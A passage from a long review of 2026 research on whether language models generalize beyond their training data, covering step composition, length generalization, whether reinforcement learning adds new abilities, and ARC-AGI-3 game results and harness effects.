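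A related method lets a model periodically summarize its reasoning and continue from the summary. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that in Sudoku experiments with this method, the segments between summaries stayed about as long as in training while the total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. The paper rightly calls this much simpler than true length generalization, but it may be all a user needs.

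### Testing new combinations

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), an influential sceptical paper, Dziri and colleagues argued that language models handle multi-step problems such as long multiplication by matching pieces of the calculation to pieces seen in training, without necessarily learning a general method. Later experiments partly support this argument, but they also show how much the result depends on the training examples and on how the intermediate steps are written out.

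Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, on five operations that reverse, rotate, duplicate, deduplicate or substitute symbols in a string. They then tested it on chains of three to nine operations:

| Fine-tuning examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, with traces | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps, with traces | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
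| Three and five steps, with traces | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three steps, no traces | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Five operations allow only 125 three-step chains, and the three-step training set had about 1,660 examples, so the set probably contained nearly all of those chains. But there are almost two million nine-step chains, and fine-tuning included none. A model that solves 79% of them must be able to combine operations in ways absent from its fine-tuning examples.

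Accuracy declines gradually, but more steeply than it would if the error rate per step stayed constant. At a constant rate, a model that solves 99.3% of three-step problems should solve about 98% of nine-step ones. Each step therefore became less reliable in longer chains, perhaps partly because duplicating symbols lengthens the strings and makes later steps harder. The model trained only on single steps had learned the operations but had no practice chaining them, and it fell much further short. It solved 22% of nine-step problems, compared with the 77% expected from its three-step score at a constant error rate.

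In another test, the researchers removed one operation from all the multi-step training examples and kept it only in single-step ones. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation. If the test chains were random, about 87% of them contained the missing operation at least once, so problems without it can explain little of that score. This is direct evidence that a model can learn a step in isolation and then use it within a chain. However, Qwen3-4B had already trained on a vast amount of text, and nobody knows how often that text included reversing or rotating a string as part of a longer task.

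The form of the trace also mattered. Each step listed the remaining operations and the current string, so the next step looked much like the start of a shorter problem. When Liang and colleagues left this information out but kept the same operations and test, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. Without the information, the model had to infer its place in the chain.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found a much larger gap between old and new combinations. They used 24 string functions and also varied which earlier results each function took as input. After fine-tuning on worked solutions that covered every function, their model solved 83% of the three-step combinations it had seen and only 22% of those it hadn't. Length can't explain the difference, since both sets had three steps. Covering every function was far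 from enough for the model to solve new combinations reliably, but it did help, since accuracy on new three-step combinations fell to 15% when the researchers left four functions out of the worked solutions.

The model lacked practice at connecting functions. Kong and colleagues started with a model that solved 4.8% of new four-step problems. Reward-based training on single functions raised the score to 14.8%, while the same amount of such training on three-step chains raised it to 42.6%. The researchers offer an explanation by proving that known parts will fit together in a new problem if, wherever parts meet, training has shown at least one choice compatible with them (a "local witness"). This condition is close to the intermediate requirement in the count of 20 operations, where a model needs to have seen the 400 pairs but not the 64 million chains.

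*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) supports that reading. The researchers varied how much the test differed from training in which operations appeared at each position and which appeared together. Performance fell as these differences grew, whether or not the models worked step by step. The researchers also warn that many reported successes of models that answer directly may be artefacts of test design. A test of "new" combinations can be easy if the model has already seen each operation in the same position and each pair of operations together, so a score means little unless researchers also report how much the test differs from training in both respects.

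### Longer chains than in training

Models have found it especially hard to solve problems longer than those they trained on. *PAR* (2026) trained networks to track the order of five objects through up to 16 rearrangements. One network had four times the usual depth and another could run its layers more times, but neither could solve problems twice as long as those in training. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights stayed near chance at 16 times the training length.

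Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that a model can solve larger problems than it was trained on. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) trained several versions of a model on problems of sizes 3 to 6 and tested them on sizes 7 to 12. The version that wrote out its steps did well on the familiar sizes but did worse on the larger ones than every other version, including the one that answered directly. Versions that kept intermediate results in their internal activity, without putting them into words, did best.

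Written traces may break down for a theoretical reason. In principle, a transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, can carry out any computation if it writes a long enough trace. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied whether it can learn to do so from short traces and then continue to longer ones. With a fixed set of symbols and the standard ways of marking positions, they find that it can't get beyond a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however large the input is. So when a transformer has to generalize from short traces, writing a trace loses its advantage on problems that need an ever longer series of dependent steps.

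Two of the obstacles are copying text with many repetitions and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues overcome both in theory by allowing the set of symbols to grow with the problem, so the trace can contain unique signposts. Their experiments show that signposts improve length generalization. Numbering the pieces in Checkers Jumping, as Pushkin and Abbé suggested, would provide such signposts. The barrier comes from a certain design and notation, and adding more examples of short problems wouldn't remove it.

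How long a model trains can also affect how well it generalizes. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that, with the usual method, performance on texts longer than those in training peaked after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher on a long-text test. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also helped substantially. The tests used long texts, not long chains of reasoning, but they show that developers can change how far a model generalizes without new kinds of training examples.

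*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports the most extreme result, though its specialized network isn't a language model. After training on additions of numbers with at most three digits, the network correctly added numbers of 5,000 digits in several runs. After training on multiplications of up to five digits, it reached 1,000 digits. Success depended on the training schedule, and the network's design suits this kind of task. Still, the result refutes any general claim that a system trained by adjusting weights can't go far beyond its examples. The question for language models is whether ordinary training leads them to rules that work far beyond their training examples.

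### More variety in training

More varied examples should help, because each new combination rules out some of the wrong rules that would otherwise fit. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) tested this with language tasks. Earlier researchers had found that models cope better with familiar words in new places than with new sentence structures, and some saw this as a weakness of transformers. Moisio and colleagues point out that the earlier training sets contained many types of word but few types of structure. When they varied the diversity of both, greater diversity improved both kinds of generalization equally.

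*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) found that training very small models on varied problem sizes helped them much more with new sizes inside the trained range than with sizes beyond it. The study held some sizes back from training. On those that lay between the trained sizes, models with traces always did better than models without them, but neither kind got very far beyond the largest trained sizes.

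Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied much broader skills in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-weight models on three kinds of abstract puzzle: deduction (finding values that make a logical formula true), induction (continuing a number sequence) and abduction (working back from a conclusion to facts that would explain it). They then tested the models on tasks in ordinary language, including detective stories and checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Scores on these tasks rose by up to 14.6 points.

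Deduction transferred best, with models trained on it doing better on other kinds of abstract puzzle in 12 of 16 set-ups, compared with 7 of 16 for induction. It also prepared models better for the detective stories than abduction did, even though abduction is closer to detective work. Llama-3.1-8B solved 26.2% of the stories after deduction training and 21.5% after abduction training, while Qwen3-8B solved 44.5% and 38.6%. Training on all three kinds together gave lower average scores on the realistic tasks than training on any single kind. But Qwen3-8B's four averages ranged only from 69.0% to 70.1%, so the ranking matters less than the finding that mixing didn't help.

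The models probably didn't improve by learning to deduce. The training traces came from two larger models, and the researchers didn't remove traces with wrong answers. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, solved only 33% of the deduction puzzles, so most of its traces for them were probably wrong. Yet both student models got their best average on the realistic tasks after training on those traces. They may have picked up a habit of working through the premises one by one, or a style of answering, more than any valid rule of inference. The gains show that training on abstract puzzles can help with quite different tasks, but not that the puzzles taught the models to solve problems outside their whole training distribution, since their pretraining data already included text about detectives and logic.

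### Where the limit lies

These results make more sense if training has to cover the individual steps and the ways they connect, but not whole chains. Models combined steps well when every step was familiar, the trace contained all the information required for the next step, and they had some practice at continuing a chain. Isolating subtasks helped because it made new problems look to the model like ones it had already seen. Models failed to combine steps when the examples left the right rule ambiguous, when the trace allowed a shortcut, or when longer problems required copying and counting that they had learned only for short ones.

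A model may do poorly even when solutions are a familiar length. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) tested seven models on TranSGrid, a test designed to require systematic use of what they had learned. Four solved 71% to 80% of ordinary new problems, but all seven did significantly worse on TranSGrid, even when the solutions were no longer than those in training. The gap persisted in larger models, where it was widest for longer solutions.

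This evidence favours a soft limit on combining known steps. Models solved chains that were absent from their fine-tuning, accuracy often declined gradually, and changes in notation, context or training method changed where they failed. The limit looks harder for operations that are missing from training altogether. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice with basic data structures transferred only weakly to more complex ones that needed skills absent from training. But some operations that look new can be broken down into familiar ones, like the driver's problem of loading seven boxes. How hard the limit is for these would depend on whether the model can find the right way to break them down.

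To measure the limit for combinations more directly, researchers could train small models from scratch on 20 operations with complete traces, hold out 40 of the 400 possible pairs of neighbouring operations, and vary how many of the other 360 each model sees. If the soft-boundary view is right, accuracy on the held-out pairs should rise as models see more of the others, because they learn that any operation can follow any other. If accuracy on each held-out pair stayed near zero until that pair appeared in the training data, these models would need to see every pair in training, which is much closer to the coverage thesis.

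## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Most of the models in these experiments on combining steps were trained on worked solutions. Reasoning models also learn from their own attempts, and researchers disagree about what that adds. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. The second possibility would considerably strengthen the coverage thesis, because a reasoning model could then solve only problems within reach of its base model, which learned from text.

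### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers usually compare the two models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, and reinforcement learning turns it into a model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

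| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who asks only once. But the base model matches it at 80 attempts and solves nearly every problem at 256. By that measure, training added no problems to the set the model can solve and removed a fifth of them.

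A score of zero is harder to interpret. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average will still score zero about 90% of the time in 1,024 attempts. Since a language model gives every token some probability, it would eventually solve any problem given unlimited attempts, so a score of zero can only mean that it didn't solve the problem in the attempts it had.

Training can also enable a model to solve problems it almost never solved before by making it more accurate on single steps. A base model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the whole chain about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it completes 82% of chains. Whether this is a new ability or better use of an old one depends on whether ability is measured by complete solutions or by single steps.

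### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the mathematics tests. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Trained models write less varied answers, but raising the sampling temperature to restore the variety didn't close the gap.

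The researchers also asked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. They measured this by perplexity, which for a solution of T tokens y₁ to y_T to a problem x is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}))

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was as low as on its own most typical answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

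That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which comes from two competition problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a solution, so it can hide an unlikely but decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution had a probability of one in a million instead of being certain, the perplexity would rise by only 1.4%.

The pass@k results are more persuasive, and so is a comparison with distillation, in which a model trains on the reasoning traces of a stronger one. The distilled model stayed well above its base model even when both were given many attempts. Training on the stronger model's text extended what the model could solve, while training on its own attempts didn't, as the coverage thesis would predict. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest that better exploration or much more training might change the result.

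Their findings are less informative about the base model itself. If it solves a hard competition problem once in 200 attempts, it may have retrieved something close to the solution or combined familiar steps in a new way. Either way, base models can solve many more problems over repeated attempts than in a single attempt.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as successful only if its reasoning, as judged by another language model, is also correct. In their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model on this stricter measure at every number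 of attempts up to 1,024.

They also explain why rewarding only the answer should improve the reasoning. A common training method, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt by

A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of R within the group. Suppose that 20% of attempts reason correctly. Of these, 90% reach the right answer, compared with 30% of the others. Then μ is 0.42 and σ is 0.49, so correct reasoning earns an average score of +0.97 and flawed reasoning −0.24. Training makes correct reasoning more common even though the checker never looks at it.

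The argument holds only if correct traces lead to right answers more often than flawed traces do. That is plausible for mathematics, but it can't be true everywhere, since training on mazes made models more accurate while fewer of their traces were valid. The argument also shows only that correct reasoning becomes more frequent, and the base model may already have been capable of it.

Lucky guesses explain only part of why base models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest arithmetic problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck.

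### Problems the base model never solves

If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training stalls at the edge of a model's ability because the problems that most need a new approach provide no training signal.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way past this obstacle in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned an old computer game, Manufactoria, into a small programming language that no model could have seen in training. Each program has to accept or reject robots according to the coloured tape they carry, for example by accepting any robot whose tape contains green, green, red, blue, blue in a row. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts at the test problems (128 at each of 100 problems), so its average success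 rate was probably below one in 4,000.

At first, the researchers rewarded only complete solutions, and the model didn't improve. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model could solve a few problems completely. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, success stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Someone who had ended this phase after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. The researchers supplied problems, tests and partial credit, but no solutions.

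This also supports the reply that earlier experiments stopped too soon. The best-known example is ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues, its longer training enabled models to solve problems on which the base model did poorly, especially puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. But more training alone can't be enough, since pass@256 kept falling as training continued in the experiment by Yue and colleagues.

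The Manufactoria method also had limits. On a harder family of problems from the same game, the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on some kinds of easier problems could replace partial credit. Pattern-matching problems prepared the model for the original task, but number-comparison problems of about the same difficulty did not.

In a further experiment, the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. It trained on features such as gravity and moving boxes separately, then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still failed nearly every problem with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats its path perfectly.

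In OMEGA, Sun and colleagues had found that models were much worse at combining skills in mathematics. Models often scored above 69% on two skills practised separately, yet mostly failed when a problem required both. The later paper suggests that a programmer can often join two pieces of simulation code without a new idea, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new plan. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a similar result from other researchers. Rewards mainly made models more reliable at using methods they already knew, and weak planning created a "coverage wall" on newer problems.

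### Learning to combine functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change strings of letters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess what each one did. In a second stage, they rewarded it for correct answers to problems that applied two functions in a row. They tested it on functions it hadn't practised in this stage.

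Rewarding the model on two-function problems raised its accuracy from about 5% to 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Rewarding it on single functions left both near zero. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same two-function problems also helped little, and accuracy on three functions never passed 2.6%. Before the two-function rewards, the model ignored the combination in more than half its answers. Afterwards it never did, and its main remaining error was getting a single function wrong.

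The pass@k curves also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. With more attempts, the base model caught up with the trained model on chains of one or two functions, but on chains of five, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier tests mostly used problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts, which left little for training to add.

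The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training to combine string functions raised the share of three-number problems solved from 17% to 35% in a model that already knew the basics of Countdown. A model with the same string training that didn't know the basics failed completely. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown itself could then solve problems with more numbers and unfamiliar arrangements of operations, but remained unreliable on expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

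*Select and Improve* (2026) casts doubt on how much of this the rewards created. When a model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains of small algebra exercises, rewards extended its ability to chains of three to five. Without those examples, rewards brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. This finding may be compatible with the Llama result, because Llama had probably been trained on a lot of code in which one function takes the output of another. Rewards may have strengthened the model's existing but weak tendency to combine steps.

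Whether or not reinforcement learning adds new abilities, developers of larger models can use it to improve how models combine skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on linked triples from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that training on combinations also improved the individual skills, so developers lose little by training this way.

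### A model whose training data is known

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested whether rewards can create an ability that was absent from the training data. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial system of rewriting rules. One rule might replace dff with b, another ae with c, and a third bc with a. The pretraining data contained only single applications of such rules, one after another. They then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the correct single letter, and limited each attempt to 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time would exceed that limit.

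At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. The trained model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only up to the level below them. It had learned shortcuts, such as using the rules ae → c and bc → a to go straight from bae to a. These shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training.

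Fine-tuning on the model's own successes worked less well than reinforcement learning because it produced many invalid shortcuts. When a solution reaches the right answer despite a false step, fine-tuning teaches the model that step too. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures, and because false steps are more common in failures, it tends to discourage them.

At least in this small world, the result refutes the claim that rewards only make existing complete solutions more likely. But the output limit created the difficulty, and with a higher limit the base model might have solved some of these problems one step at a time. Each shortcut also combines steps the model had already learned. As Abdulsalam and colleagues put it, "The base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures." The results also depended on the pretraining data. When simplifying steps appeared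 there mostly in isolation, the model hardly ever learned shortcuts, even when such steps were just as common overall.

An experiment that trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits suggests that larger models can learn general shortcuts and not just particular strings. After training, the model correctly reduced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X in seven of nine test circuits. The two expressions are equivalent because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. The earlier fine-tuning had never demonstrated this simplification, and none of the rewarded problems had required it.

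### From short chains to long ones

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, asked which training problems let a model learn a method that also works on longer problems. The model sees a shuffled list of the links in two chains of points and must find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. It is rewarded only for naming the right end.

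Suppose an untrained model jumps to the wrong chain on one step in ten. If it starts next to the end, it usually finishes on the right chain, so the reward is strong evidence of whether its step was good. If it starts 20 steps away, it has only a 12% chance of never jumping. Otherwise its answer is right only about half the time, so the reward provides almost no evidence about any single step.

The researchers prove both halves of this for a simplified one-layer model. If a fraction c of the practice problems start near the end of a chain of length n, the model learns to take each step correctly with probability at least 1 − ε in a training time proportional to

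n² / (c·ε²)

and it does so from any starting point, including ones further away than any in practice. If every practice problem starts far from the end, the model stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. The proof assumes that the base model already prefers stepping forwards to stepping backwards, so the rewards amplify a weak tendency and don't create one from nothing.

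They then tested the idea on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others:

| Model | Complexity of test | Practice at that complexity only | Practice at all levels up to it | Practice at lower levels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% (levels 1 to 10) |
| Model pretrained on this task | 20 | 43.2% | 84.8% | 78.7% (levels 1 to 17) |

The second row is the better test of coverage because the researchers controlled the pretraining data and kept it simpler than the test problems. The reinforcement learning problems were also simpler than the test, yet accuracy was only six points lower than with practice up to the full level. Kambhampati's inference horizon suggests a much sharper fall, though three extra levels is a small increase. Practice on very simple problems alone did not work, so the model needed some range of difficulty.

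### A sound method that the model abandons

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) report a case where a method did not carry over. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and one of its outputs, and rewarded it for finding two inputs that produce that output. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5 and the output is 3021, a solver can work backwards, since the first digit must be 3 or 8, the second 0 or 5, and so on. It can also guess whole numbers and check them, but this is hopeless for longer outputs.

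After training, the model got about 90% right on functions it had never practised, and worked backwards in 85% of its answers. The researchers then made the problems harder in three ways without changing their format. When they asked for more solutions, accuracy stayed above 80%. On longer outputs, and on functions whose output differs in length from the input, the model worked backwards less than half the time and often guessed until it ran out of tokens. Its accuracy fell to 6% on the functions that change length. The model worked backwards far less often on all three harder sets, while its accuracy fell gradually as the problems moved further from those in training.

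Adding training problems with only one correct answer nearly doubled the use of the better method and raised accuracy on the harder sets. These problems were less like the test, which always asked for several answers. They probably helped because guessing rarely succeeds on them. In the example with remainders, 16 of the 10,000 four-digit strings are correct, so a guess has a 1 in 625 chance of succeeding. With a single correct answer, the chance is 1 in 10,000, and the rewards go almost entirely to working backwards.

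This is a problem for any version of the coverage thesis that measures coverage by similarity, because less similar training data improved the results. It doesn't clearly support the soft-boundary view either, because the model had a method that worked on new functions but stopped using it when the problems became harder. Before the model wrote any reasoning, Pang and Wang could predict from its internal activity whether it would guess or work backwards. After the mixed training, they could predict this only once the model had processed the whole function, so its method may have begun to depend on the problem.

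### Training data that the model writes itself

A base model learns from a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, and every update changes the attempts it makes next, so the training distribution shifts throughout training.

This movement can let a model learn to solve new problems. If a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate to one in 50, 28% of groups will contain one, and the model can start learning from problems from which it had learned almost nothing. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves used this process to surpass the best human players. Language models have a far larger space to search and depend more on what they learned beforehand, so Go shows what is possible in principle more than what to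 expect from them.

If the model's own attempts count as training data, the coverage thesis is true by definition for every practice problem the model solves. It still predicts that a trained model can solve new problems only if they resemble ones it has already solved. The failures on unfamiliar motion fit that prediction, and the success on longer systems of equations counts against its stricter forms. This version of the thesis also doesn't explain where the data came from, because the first time the model solved each practice problem, that solution wasn't yet in the data. Blind chance won't produce twenty correct steps in a row, so an earlier version of the model must have combined known steps in a new way. A defender who accepts this concedes that the model can recombine what it knows to a considerable degree, and that each round of successes supplies material for the next.

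If only the developers' texts and problems count as the training distribution, the thesis implies that rewards can't take a model beyond what those covered. The rewriting experiment shows that this is false for complete solutions. The evidence much better supports the narrower claim that the data must contain the basic steps and some examples of one step leading to another. When such examples were missing in *Select and Improve*, training with rewards failed to teach models to combine steps. It also rarely produced shortcuts when pretraining had presented the steps in isolation. This limit is real but much looser than "bounded by the training distribution" suggests.

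The checker also provides information that no text contained. Nobody had published programs in the new Manufactoria language, so the model learned from the test results which ones worked. How much a model can learn this way depends partly on which problems its developers can pose and check automatically. In subjects where nobody can build a reliable checker, a model has to rely much more on what people have already written, so the coverage thesis may describe it better there than in mathematics or programming.

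## What unfamiliar games, open mathematics and research tasks show

In most of the experiments so far, somebody already knew the answers, so a critic could suspect that the training data contained them or something close. That suspicion is harder to maintain when nobody has published a solution. During 2026, language models worked out the rules of unpublished games and proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They did much worse at original AI research. A defender of the coverage thesis can always reply that training must have covered whatever a model solves, so it is more useful to ask which versions of the thesis still have definite content after these results.

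### Picture puzzles that may have become familiar

ARC-AGI is a series of tests, begun in 2019, that measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so old solutions should be useless. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that base models still do poorly on the first version, and that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first to show real ability on it. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on the second version (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

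The foundation itself suspects that models have now trained on many puzzles like these. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions by computer, and train the model on the reasoning traces that succeeded. After millions of rounds, few test puzzles will be very different from ones the model has practised. As evidence, the technical report cites a trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The trace shows that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the model's score.

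A model can also reach a correct answer through a rule that the puzzle's designer didn't intend. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger and colleagues had models solve puzzles of this kind and state the rules behind their answers. Some models matched human accuracy when they received the puzzles as text, but their rules captured the intended idea far less often than people's did and often relied on surface features. For instance, if the intended rule is to pick the largest object, and that object also has the highest colour number in every example, a rule about colour numbers solves the puzzle but fails where the two don't coincide. When the puzzles were given as images, the models often stated a suitable rule but failed to apply it. The study is good evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of understanding, but weaker evidence of how the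 models reached their answers, because a stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the mechanisms of earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects.

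The foundation published 25 games, with 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026), and kept another 110 games hidden. It uses half of the hidden games to test commercial models and the other half for its competition. The designers designed the hidden games to be harder than the public ones and different from them. They also checked that the games differed from each other. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

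A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level it completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number among the human testers who completed that level. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 therefore gets 25%. The score for a game is a weighted average over its levels, in which the first level counts once, the second twice and so on, and an unfinished level counts as zero. Beating the human number earns a small bonus, but the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

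In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first three, as efficiently as people do, gets (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as people do, it gets 10%. A model can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

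### Scores from March to December

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the hidden games at launch was 0.51%. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its analysis *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal's account of the December figures. The two columns show scores for different harnesses, which are the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts.

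| Release in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (launch of the test) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

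(ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but it can't be the standard one, on which the model scored 81.2%.)

Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two columns. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made it too. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in under two months.

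The improvement is limited to a few companies' models. ARC Prize lists game scores of 10.1% for Grok 4.7, 5.8% for one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 2.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, all from September or later. Inkling 2 Small nearly matched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the second version's picture puzzles (81.7% against 83.9%), but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% on the games. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap on the games. Even so, a model can evidently be very good at inferring rules from static examples and still do very badly when it has to discover the rules by acting, so high scores on the picture puzzles are weak evidence of a general ability to learn.

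### What the harness supplies

OpenAI looked into Sol's low score because the model had done well at commercial games. The standard harness kept the short reply sent with each move but discarded the private reasoning behind it, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about forty screens.

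OpenAI then reran Sol, keeping its reasoning and summarizing its older history instead of deleting it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The changes let the model keep what it had already worked out but told it nothing about the games, so much of what looked like an inability to learn was forgetting. As with the long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, a test of unfamiliar reasoning had also measured a more mundane limit, in this case how much of its earlier work the model could retain.

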